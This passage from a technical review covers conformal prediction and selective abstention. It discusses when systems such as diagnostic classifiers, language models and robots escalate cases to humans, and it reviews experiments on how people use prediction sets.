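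*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for two labels. The error rate of single-label sets is the overall miss rate minus the share of empty sets, divided by the share of single-label sets. If 40 of the 1,000 sets were empty, they would account for 40 of the 100 misses, and the error rate among the 700 single-label sets would be 60/700, or 8.6%. With more than two labels, larger sets can also miss, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the error rate. According to the paper, earlier work applied the formula to split conformal prediction without allowing for chance variation in the calibration sample.

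A poor model makes the problem much worse. If a model's scores are pure noise, a procedure with two possible labels can still reach 90% coverage on 1,000 cases by returning both labels for 800 and a random label for the other 200. The system then escalates the 800 cases to a human and gets half of the remaining 200 wrong.

*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds sets that contain a single label more often at the same coverage, and reports a good balance between this goal and small average set size. With two labels and no empty sets, having more single-label sets would also lower the error rate among them, because the same 100 misses would be spread over more cases. With 800 single-label sets, the error rate would be 12.5%.

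The system should also escalate when the prediction set is empty, whatever the reason. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign of novelty, meaning a case unlike the training data, and a set with both labels as a sign of ambiguity. But what an empty set indicates depends on the score. The patient with probabilities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24 got an empty set because the model gave all four conditions similar probabilities, which is ambiguity.

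Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, tested the single-label trigger on three language models that debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds. In 586 cases, debate led the models to agree on the same wrong answer. The final set did not contain exactly one label in 81.9% of these cases, so the system would have escalated them to a human and acted on the other 106 or so. On the main benchmark, accuracy was between 90.0% and 96.8% for questions that reached a single label before the last round. Simple thresholds on the models' combined probability caught about as many of the shared mistakes, so the advantage of the sets is their coverage guarantee and the shortlist they give the human.

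### A guarantee for the accepted cases

Coverage does limit one kind of error. The system acts on a wrong single label only when the set misses, so at most 10% of all cases are both accepted and wrong. A hospital may instead want to limit the error rate among accepted cases, which researchers call selective risk. (They also call the share of accepted cases "coverage" or, as in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), "participation". It has nothing to do with the coverage of a prediction set.)

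A system that abstains on some cases can measure its error rate over all cases or only over those it accepts. If it accepts 100 of 1,000 patients and gets 50 of them wrong, its error rate is 5% over all patients but 50% over accepted ones. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) offer methods for controlling both rates. They recommend the first for a user with a fixed limit on total harm, and the second for one who wants to accept only low-risk cases.

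Some methods compute an e-value E for each new case from the calibration data. If L is the unknown loss from accepting the case, between 0 and 1, then L × E must average at most 1. To limit the average loss over all cases to α, the system can accept a case when E is at least 1/α. For an accepted case, α × E is at least 1, so L is at most α × L × E. A rejected case adds no loss, so the average loss is at most α.

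Limiting the loss per accepted case takes stronger evidence. With m new cases, the system can accept k if each of those k has an e-value of at least m/(αk). For 100 patients and α = 0.05, accepting all of them requires e-values of at least 20, while accepting only ten requires e-values of at least 200. The guarantee counts a batch with no accepted cases as zero loss, so a system that accepts nobody on nine days out of ten and is wrong about every patient it accepts on the tenth would have a measured risk of only 10%. Bai and Jin note that with large batches, their measure comes close to the error rate among accepted cases.

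*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that selective risk is harder to control than average loss because the number of accepted cases is random. A stricter threshold can also raise the error rate, as with the image classifier that could decline to answer. An older approach, which *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces to Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017, picks a threshold that keeps selective risk below the target with high confidence.

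Suppose the hospital uses a binomial test to be 95% confident that at most 10% of accepted cases are wrong. If a threshold fixed in advance accepts 100 calibration cases, at most four of them can be wrong, because a system with a true error rate of 10% would make so few errors only 2.4% of the time. If the hospital tries 20 thresholds and wants the same confidence in whichever it picks, the simplest correction divides the test's 5% significance level by 20, which lowers the limit to two errors in 100. More data allows a higher observed error rate. With 700 accepted cases and one threshold, the limit is 56 errors, or 8%.

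The hospital therefore has to escalate more cases than it would if it knew the true error rates, and the smaller the calibration sample, the more it has to escalate. It may also find that no threshold passes.

An agent can accept a case and still give it a set of labels instead of just one. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to accept cases and another to set the size of their sets. A hospital could escalate the most unclear images and apply maximin to the sets for the rest. The guarantee would then apply separately to the patients whose images were not escalated.

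### Comparing a certificate with the cost

A decision maker who cares about expected loss over all cases doesn't need a separate guarantee for accepted ones. Andrews and Chen consider someone who receives a recommended action with a certificate R that fails with probability at most α. Losses lie between 0 and 1, and falling back on a safe default costs C. The decision maker accepts the recommendation only if R ≤ C. There are three possibilities:

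- The decision maker takes the default, and the loss is C.
- The decision maker accepts and the certificate holds, so the loss is at most R, which is at most C.
- The decision maker accepts and the certificate fails. The loss can be as high as 1, which is 1 − C more than the default.

The last case has a probability of at most α, so the expected loss is at most

C + α(1 − C).

With C = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this is 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.24. A marginal guarantee is enough because the argument holds even if every failed certificate falls on an accepted case.

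The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's certificates. If each utility is converted to a loss of (10 − utility)/10, the specialist's utility of 6 becomes a loss of 0.4. With α = 0.1, the expected loss is at most 0.46, so the average utility is at least 5.4.

This bound is always above C, so it can't by itself justify accepting any recommendation. Someone who cares only about the worst case should escalate every case. The worst case can happen. For example, an analyst could give a certificate of 0 to a random 5% of cases and a certificate of 1 to the rest. If every recommended action has a loss of 1, these certificates are still valid, but the decision maker would accept only the recommendations with false certificates and have an expected loss of 0.24.

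Andrews and Chen give another bound, α plus the average of the smaller of R and C, which is lower when certificates are better. Suppose α = 0.05 and C = 0.2, half of the cases have a certificate of 0.05, and the rest have certificates above 0.2. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.175, which is lower than the loss of 0.2 from escalating every case.

They also work out what to do when the decision maker has beliefs about typical losses and gives some weight to the worst case. Suppose the decision maker expects the actual loss to be half the certificate. Based on expected loss alone, they would accept certificates up to 0.4, twice the cost of the default. Unless the decision maker is too worried about the worst case to accept anything, the best policy is to accept every certificate up to 0.2 and accept those between 0.2 and 0.4 with a probability that can fall as the certificate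 gets worse. For one degree of worry, this policy accepts everything up to 0.28 and four-fifths of the cases at 0.3. So R ≤ C is a cautious cutoff for someone who trusts the analyst.

### Known probabilities and undecided answers

If the agent knows the probabilities, it doesn't need certificates. C.-K. Chow worked out the best policy for classifiers in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and rejecting the case has a loss of λ. Naming a label with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should reject the case if its most probable label has a probability below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2, it rejects the case if that probability is below 80%.

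By the same reasoning, the hospital should escalate a treatment decision when no action has a higher expected utility than escalating. It should apply this rule to treatments instead of diagnoses, as the patient with a 50% chance of pneumonia and a 32% chance of COVID-19 shows. Chow's rule for labels would reject this patient at λ = 0.2, but Additional Testing has an expected utility of 7.38, compared with 6 for escalating to the specialist.

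Certificates lead to more escalation than known probabilities do. If a patient has pneumonia with probability 85% and is otherwise healthy, Antibiotics has an expected utility of 8.8, so there is no reason to call the specialist. But a set with 90% coverage for this patient has to include both conditions, so the best certificate is 4 and the hospital escalates. It does so partly because it doesn't trust the model's probabilities, and partly because the guarantee doesn't account for how good the likely outcome is.

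Utility-discounted accuracy, a metric for evaluating set-valued classifiers, gives partial credit for an undecided answer. A correct single label scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. If the classifier returns two labels and one is correct, guessing between them at random would score 0.5 on average. Common versions of the metric give the pair 0.65 or 0.80 instead, on the grounds that users would rather know the classifier is unsure than get a guess. In a problem with only two labels, a pair is always correct, so the classifier should return both labels whenever the likelier one has a probability below the pair's score. This is Chow's rule, with λ = 0.35 for a score of 0.65 and λ = 0.2 for a score of 0.80.

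These values are conventions, and a hospital can work out its own from what happens after the classifier returns a pair of diagnoses. If a specialist then finds the right diagnosis 90% of the time, and the specialist's time counts as a loss of 0.1 on the same scale, the pair is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If nobody is available to review it, the pair may be worth very little.

### Language models that abstain

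In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) used conformal risk control to decide when a language model should say "I don't know". They sampled several answers to each question, asked the model how many of them agreed, and let the system answer only if enough did. The loss is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 otherwise, so requiring more agreement never raises it. They acknowledge that this method can't detect a mistake the model makes every time.

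One kind of guarantee limits the probability that the model both answers and is wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that users can see whether the model has answered, so they need to know how often its answers are right. They use Bayes' rule to derive a bound on that rate. Suppose a model would get 60% of questions right, and a threshold lets it answer half of all questions, including 80% of those it would get right. Then 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 96% of the answers it gives are correct, apart from a small correction for sample size.

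The proof isn't quite exact, because it treats the share of correct answers in the calibration data as the model's true accuracy. The two are equal only on average, so with few calibration questions the bound can be too high. In tests on six datasets with small models, the method averaged 75.0% accuracy on the questions it answered, the highest of the methods compared. The user chooses how often the model answers but can't set its accuracy directly.

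A system can lower its error rate by answering less often, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that abstention methods should be compared at the same answer rate.

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) use a credal set instead of a calibrated threshold. They fine-tune five variants of one language model on the same data with different settings. Each answer's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest that any variant gives it. If interval dominance leaves only one answer, the system commits to it. Otherwise, it returns all the remaining answers.

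On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73–91% of the time and was right in 89–98% of those cases. With the wrong supporting text, its commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. On open-ended questions about a passage, the rate fell from 31–48% to 4–8%. The system could therefore detect some bad inputs without labelled examples of them, although it has no guarantee on its error rate.

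The one surviving answer may not be probable enough to act on, as with the credal classifier that returned only {Pneumonia}. Manchingal and colleagues also give a rule that accounts for how bad a mistake is. If a right answer has utility 1, a wrong one −κ and abstaining 0, then committing to an answer with probability p has expected utility p − κ(1 − p). Under Γ-maximin, the agent commits if the answer's lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.5 for κ = 1 and 0.9 for κ = 9. This is Chow's rule with the lower probability in place of a known probability. In their experiments, interval dominance almost always led to the same decision as this rule with κ = 1, so a user for whom mistakes are serious should set κ explicitly.

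The experiments also included harmful requests. Two of the three models usually committed on these, and the committed answers were refusals. Commitment measures how settled the model's answer is, so a system can't use it to identify which requests need a human's attention.

### Robots that ask for help

KnowNo, the system in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), is an early example of handing cases to a human with a guarantee that covers the robot and the human together. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction then selects a set of these options. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a human to choose. The labels here are actions, so the number of labels in the set is a more reasonable trigger for asking a human than it is when the labels are diagnoses.

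If the prediction set contains the right option, the plan succeeds, because the robot either has no other option or asks the human, who picks the right one. If the set doesn't contain the right option, the human halts the robot, except when the set has only one option and the robot acts without asking. A guarantee on coverage is therefore also a guarantee on the success rate. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest score that any correct step receives during a task, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

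In a food-sorting test with a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps, so a human had to be nearby almost all the time. In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, its plans were right 87% of the time, and it asked for help in 67% of trials. It completed only 76% of tasks because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, plans were still right 87% of the time, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases.

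In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) use the outcome of the whole task to calibrate when a robot asks for help. The robot copies from stored demonstrations, and a small network estimates how far its next movement is from what an expert would do. If the estimate is above a threshold, an expert takes over for that step. The size of an error in one movement may not reflect how much it harms the task, so they don't interpret the threshold directly. Instead, they run every calibration task at every candidate threshold and apply the binomial test to the failures. Of the thresholds that pass, they choose the one with the fewest requests for help.

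Across three models and four sets of simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a robot that never asks for help, and it met the target in most settings. Some of that gain comes from the expert's work, so the number of requests matters as much as the success rate. Calibration is also laborious outside a simulator, since 100 tasks and 20 thresholds require 2,000 runs, each from a controlled starting position.

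### When escalation is safe

These guarantees treat the human as reliable and available. Escalation can make decisions worse if either assumption fails.

The human has to be better than the system on the cases it escalates, which are usually the hard ones. Suppose a specialist reads 97% of clear images correctly and 62% of unclear ones, while the model gets 95% and 65%. If four images in five are clear, the specialist is right 90% of the time overall and the model 89%. But if the hospital escalates only the unclear images, accuracy on those images falls from 65% to 62%. The hospital should therefore estimate the cost C from cases it would actually escalate. KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the human always picks the right option if it is in the set. If the human gets one request in ten wrong and the robot asks for help in 67% of tasks, the success rate can fall by almost seven percentage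 points.

The human also needs enough time for all the escalated cases. A hospital whose specialists can review 30% of patients can use Xu and colleagues' method to choose a threshold at which the system handles about 70% itself. The number of escalations still varies from day to day. With 100 independent patients a day and an average of 30 escalations, more than 35 patients would need review about one day in nine. If specialists rush on those days, the estimate of C no longer holds. The hospital could instead accept worse certificates when the queue is long, but with α = 0.05, raising the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the bound on expected loss from 0.24 to 0.335.

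Escalation also requires that the agent can wait safely. A robot sorting food can stop and ask, but a car at speed can't pause until someone answers, and a patient may get worse while waiting. C should include the harm from the delay. If the agent can't wait safely, it needs a fallback action that it can take alone.

Finally, the calibration has to hold when the data change. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) warns that prediction intervals can become too wide to inform a decision after such changes, and calls for a reliable way to abstain. Wide intervals at least send cases to a human. But a new scanner could also make the model confidently wrong, and then the sets would stay small and the cases wouldn't be escalated. Bai and Jin extend their method to changes in the mix of cases, but the extension doesn't cover changes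 in how images relate to conditions.

Escalation can change the system. Liu and colleagues add the expert's corrections to the robot's stored demonstrations, which alters its later behaviour, and they give a theorem on how to preserve the guarantee as this happens. A hospital that retrains its model on escalated cases would have to calibrate it again. The hospital would also learn the specialist's diagnosis only for escalated patients, so it could miss errors among accepted patients. It could find these errors by also sending the specialist a random sample of accepted cases. If the error rate among accepted cases rose from 5% to 15%, a sample of 100 would contain about 15 errors instead of five.

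## Do people decide better when shown a prediction set?

The decision rules assume an agent that follows them exactly. A doctor who sees a prediction set may use it differently, so experiments are needed to find out whether sets help people. Researchers have tried two designs. With free choice, people see the set but can give any answer. With restricted choice, they have to pick from the set.

### Why restricting people can help

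Restricted choice can raise accuracy, even though a person is certain to be wrong whenever the set misses the true label. Suppose people label 76% of images correctly on their own and the sets have 95% coverage. Restricted choice raises their accuracy if they pick the true label from more than 80% of the sets that contain it, since 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Picking the true label from one of these sets is often easier than picking it from the full list, because the set excludes many of the wrong labels.

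Requiring people to choose from the prediction set can work even if they don't know how far to trust it. With free choice, they have to judge when the set is wrong. Out of 1,000 sets with 95% coverage, 50 miss the true label, and a person with free choice can still answer some of those cases correctly. But if that person also picks a label outside 5% of the 950 correct sets, about 48 answers will be wrong as a result, which could cancel nearly all of the possible gain from the 50 misses.

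An early paper on restricted choice, Straitouri and others (2023), tested it only on simulated experts. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) then compared restricted choice with free choice in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, where 2,751 online participants gave 194,407 labels to noisy photographs in 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. Restricted choice led to higher accuracy than free choice at every coverage level worth considering.

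To explain this, they counted two kinds of answer under free choice: correct answers when the set missed the true label, and wrong answers when the set contained it. The second kind was more common. However, it includes wrong labels picked from inside the set, which restricting participants to the set wouldn't prevent. The direct comparison of accuracy is therefore better evidence than the explanation.

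Under this approach, coverage is a setting to tune. Lower coverage gives shorter sets, which are easier to choose from but omit the true label more often. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez look for the best level by testing different ones on people. To speed up the search, they assume that someone who picks the true label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it, so they can infer from one answer what would have happened at many other levels. With 120 calibration images, there are 120 possible levels. The algorithm repeatedly tests the middle remaining level, and each answer settles about half of those remaining, so it needs about seven answers instead of 120.

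Nobody can check this assumption for an individual, because a person can't see the same image afresh with a different set. But on average, participants were more accurate with smaller sets, except on easy images. When the researchers scrambled the answers on every image to break the assumption, accuracy at the level the search selected was only 3.8% below the best possible.

### When the set leaves out the true label

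Restricted choice can raise average accuracy and still make some decisions worse. When the system causes an error that a person would not have made alone, researchers call it counterfactual harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies this harm under restricted choice.

Suppose patients have probabilities of 0.50 for Pneumonia, 0.32 for COVID-19, 0.10 for Lung Opacity and 0.08 for Normal. A radiologist always recognises a healthy lung and a lung opacity, but can only guess between pneumonia and COVID-19. Without help, the radiologist is right for half of the 82% of patients who have one of those two conditions and for all of the other 18%, which comes to 59%. Now suppose the system only lets the radiologist choose from {Normal, Pneumonia, Lung Opacity}. The radiologist no longer has to guess, and is right for the 68% of patients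 who don't have COVID-19.

So a set with 68% coverage leads to more correct diagnoses than the full list, which has 100% coverage. But with the smaller set, every patient with COVID-19 gets the wrong diagnosis, including the half whom the radiologist would have diagnosed correctly. Overall, the system changes 25% of diagnoses from wrong to right and 16% from right to wrong. A hospital that worries most about missing COVID-19 should reject this set, even though it raises accuracy.

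If the assumption about smaller sets holds, restricted choice harms someone only when the set leaves out the true label, so sets with 95% coverage cause harm in at most 5% of cases. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also let participants choose any label when the set was empty.

### What people gain when they can choose freely

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial of free choice. Each of the 450 online participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. Participants got no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set. The conformal sets had the same target coverage as the lists of three, so they differed from the lists only in being smaller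 on average and varying in size with the model's uncertainty.

| Task | Average set size | Accuracy of the model alone | Benefit of sets over no help | Benefit of sets over three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 83.3% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 67.2% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 91.1% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The benefits are differences in average accuracy, measured in standard deviations between participants. All six are statistically significant. On the emotion task, participants shown conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, and those shown three labels were right 55.4% of the time.

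Much of the benefit came from sets with a single label. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with larger sets (2.77 labels on average) at the same target coverage, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before at each set size, but fewer sets had only one label. A single-label set is much like an ordinary prediction shown only when the model is confident, so some of the gain may depend little on showing sets.

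On the emotion and name tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with its help. The sets contained the right emotion 91.8% of the time, but participants picked it from those sets at most about 64% of the time. They might have done better if they had known which label the model rated most likely, but rankings and probabilities were deliberately left off the screen. The trial shows that sets of varying size are better than fixed lists of three, but not that they are better than a single prediction or a probability forecast.

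Participants chose an answer from the conformal set at about the stated coverage rate, for example 92% of the time on the emotion task. Their overall level of trust therefore seems appropriate, but this doesn't show that they rejected the sets that lacked the correct answer. For objects that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and buckets, people shown sets tended to do worse than people without help.

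The sets didn't reliably save time either. They made people significantly faster on the name task, but on the emotion task people without help were quickest.

### Large sets and unfamiliar images

A second experiment had less favourable results. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), about 600 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They were given either no help, the model's top prediction, its top ten predictions, or a conformal set. The top prediction and the top ten came with the model's probabilities, while the conformal set listed its labels in order without probabilities. Half of the photographs were ordinary, and the other half had blur, snow or frost added so that they were unlike the calibration data.

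On ordinary photographs that were hard for the model, participants were right 74.2% of the time with sets averaging about 8 labels, compared with 64.5% with the top ten predictions and 55.6% with the top prediction, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap. When the sets averaged about 51 labels, accuracy with sets was only 52.8%. On easy photographs, sets didn't help more than the other displays. On easy distorted photographs, participants did worse with sets, at 79.5% accuracy, than with the top ten (85.7%) or the top prediction (89.6%).

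The sets' main advantage was on hard distorted photographs.

| Average set size | No help | Top prediction | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The sets had grown so much that they contained the true label for 90% of these photographs. The top ten contained it for 60% in the first row and 20% in the second. A fixed list can't grow when the model is less accurate, so it misleads people more often. But in the second row, people did just as well with no help as with a set of 91 labels. Each row covers only ten photographs, so one or two unusual ones could change the figures noticeably.

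Averaged over easy and hard distorted photographs, people did only about four percentage points better with prediction sets than with the other displays. Jessica Hullman, whose lab ran the study, writes in a blog post that coverage stayed above 80% across all the distorted images. The experiment therefore didn't test how well people decide when coverage falls far below the guaranteed level.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Cresswell and colleagues used 10 to 20 labels, and their sets averaged about two labels, which people can read quickly. With 1,000 labels, as in the other experiment, a set can be longer than people want to read. When participants with sets got an ordinary photograph wrong, the set contained the right label 60% of the time. Reading also takes time, and participants shown sets or the top ten labels were slightly slower than the others. Cresswell and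 colleagues also didn't test a single prediction with a probability, which worked best on easy distorted images in the other experiment.

Participants did not seem to notice that sets helped more than the other displays. Those who used sets earned about $0.98 more than people without help, the largest gain of any display. They were willing to pay $1.78 to use the sets again, which was more than the sets had earned them but almost the same as people offered for the other displays.

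Doctors may use sets differently from online workers labelling everyday objects. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) lists a randomised trial with radiologists as future work. The trial should measure diagnostic accuracy and time taken, and include both novices and experts. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares sets with the labels that several experts gave to images of cervical cells. The sets matched the experts' labels exactly only about a third of the time. A set with good coverage may therefore be a poor guide to which diagnoses experts consider plausible, though the comparison doesn't test whether seeing the set would help them.

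### The case against prediction sets

Hullman, Wu and colleagues argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it is unclear how people should use a prediction set. A set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely, so there is no single best way to use it to maximize expected utility. People have to add their own beliefs, and the result depends on how they do it.

Suppose a doctor initially thinks a patient has a 1/2 probability of being healthy, 1/3 of having pneumonia and 1/6 of having COVID-19. The doctor is then shown the prediction set {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, which has 90% coverage. Hullman and colleagues describe one natural approach, which is to give the set a total probability of 90% and divide it in the doctor's original ratio of two to one. Pneumonia then has a probability of 60%, COVID-19 30% and Normal 10%. With the original utilities, Antibiotics has an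 expected utility of 7.1 and Additional Testing 7.0, so the doctor prescribes antibiotics.

But the 90% is an average over all patients. If sets like this one are wrong 30% of the time, the doctor should order the test, because its expected utility is about 6.3, compared with 6.0 for the alternative. A doctor who misreads coverage as confidence in a single case can therefore choose the wrong treatment.

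Even specialists describe coverage as the probability that a particular set contains the answer. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a 95% set of two diseases means the patient has one of them with 95% probability. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants doing the emotion task saw "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" followed by the labels in the set. The same researchers warn that the guarantee may not hold among cases with large sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may think very few calibration cases are enough, because the usual guarantee holds for any number of them.

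Maximin is one answer to the objection that there is no best way to use a prediction set, but it suits only risk-averse users. Hullman and colleagues accept that doctors may have good reason to be risk-averse, but they doubt that people generally follow maximin, because participants in the image-labelling study reported other strategies. Some looked through the set first and judged its labels, while others made their own guess first and then checked whether it was in the set.

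But those participants had no reason to use maximin. If a right label is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, every label has a worst case of 0 once the set contains two labels, so maximin can't choose between them. Treatment decisions are different. In interviews by Lu and others in 2022, clinicians said they would use sets to identify patients who should stay in hospital and to rule out conditions that could make a treatment dangerous. A doctor who withholds a drug because the set contains such a condition is doing much the same as maximin.

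Wang and Dobriban offer a rule for people who care about expected loss, but it still assumes the worst case. It also requires a full table of losses, which a doctor reading a screen is unlikely to work through.

In defense of sets, Hullman and colleagues point out that people don't use probabilities ideally either. Someone who treats 80% as certain may take alternatives more seriously when they are listed. In the blog post, Hullman suggests that even a set with a misleading guarantee can be useful if it makes people think more broadly. This is plausible, but it supports showing people alternatives, which a list of the top three or ten also does.

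A person who knew exactly how X-rays relate to conditions would learn nothing from a set or probabilities based on the same X-ray. Both can help only because people's knowledge is incomplete. But hospitals keep doctors in charge partly because doctors know things the model doesn't, such as that a patient's whole family has COVID-19. The model's guarantee doesn't account for this knowledge, and under restricted choice the doctor can't use it to restore a label that the set left out.

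### Targets other than coverage

Which prediction sets are best depends on who uses them. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) considers two imaginary readers, one who always recognises the true label if it is in the set and one who picks a label from the set at random. Suppose one system always gives three labels with 95% coverage, and another always gives two with 90% coverage. The first reader is right 95% of the time with three labels and 90% with two, while the random reader is right about 32% and 45% of the time. The first reader would do best with the full list of labels, so doesn't need a prediction set.

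Real experts fall between these extremes and can tell some labels apart better than others. Leaving out a label helps if they would otherwise confuse it with the true one, as with the radiologist who can't distinguish pneumonia from COVID-19. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) therefore defines the best threshold for restricted choice as the one that gives the expert the highest average accuracy. Complementarity usually means that a person and a model do better together than either would alone.

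Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, apply the same idea to actions. In their game, 1,600 participants fought a wildfire by choosing which burning tile to put out next. An AI agent scored every tile, and participants could choose only tiles whose score was within some margin of the best. A margin of zero leaves essentially no choice, and the largest allows every tile. The researchers tuned the margin using the points participants earned rather than coverage.

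People using the system scored about 30% more than people playing alone and over 2% more than the AI agent. The agent alone could therefore have provided most of the improvement. The 2% still matters because it shows that people added something, even though they played much worse than the agent on their own. The sets contained actions, so participants didn't have to work out how to act on a list of possible outcomes.

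Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, have the expert go first. The doctor proposes a set of diagnoses, and the model removes some and adds others. They replace the coverage target with two requirements:

- when the doctor's set contains the true condition, the final set loses it with probability at most ε;
- when the doctor's set misses the true condition, the final set includes it with probability at least 1 − δ.

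They call a failure to meet the first requirement counterfactual harm, although it concerns the doctor's set rather than the final diagnosis. The second requirement is their version of complementarity. They prove that the smallest sets meeting both requirements can be built with two probability thresholds, one for labels the doctor proposed and one for the rest.

Suppose the doctor proposes {Pneumonia, Lung Opacity} for one of the patients in the radiologist example, and the model keeps a proposed label if its probability is at least 0.15 and adds any other label if its probability is at least 0.30. The model then removes Lung Opacity (0.10) and adds COVID-19 (0.32), so the final set is {Pneumonia, COVID-19}.

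Overall coverage now depends on how often the doctor's set contains the true condition. If it does for 90% of patients, and ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, coverage is at least 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 92.5%. To set the thresholds, the hospital divides its calibration patients into those whose condition was in the doctor's set and those whose condition the doctor missed. If the doctor is good, the second group is small. If it has fewer than 19 patients, a hospital that wants to recover 95% of the doctor's misses would have to add every label to every set.

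Noorani and colleagues tested the method on images, medical diagnosis from text, and numerical predictions. They could choose ε and δ so that the joint sets had higher coverage, were smaller, or both, compared with the human's or the model's sets alone. The tests measured the sets' coverage and size, but the doctor still has to choose a treatment from the final set.

Doctors may also change what they propose once they learn how the model responds. A doctor who knows that the model usually catches COVID-19 may stop listing it, and the old calibration data then no longer represent new cases. Noorani and colleagues therefore adjust the thresholds after every case, much as adaptive conformal inference does. If the doctor's set contained the true condition, only the threshold for labels the doctor proposed changes, and otherwise only the threshold for the remaining labels does. *Multi-Round Human-AI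 Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends this to several exchanges about the same case. The model's first set can then influence the doctor's next proposal, so users have to define harm and complementarity over the whole conversation.
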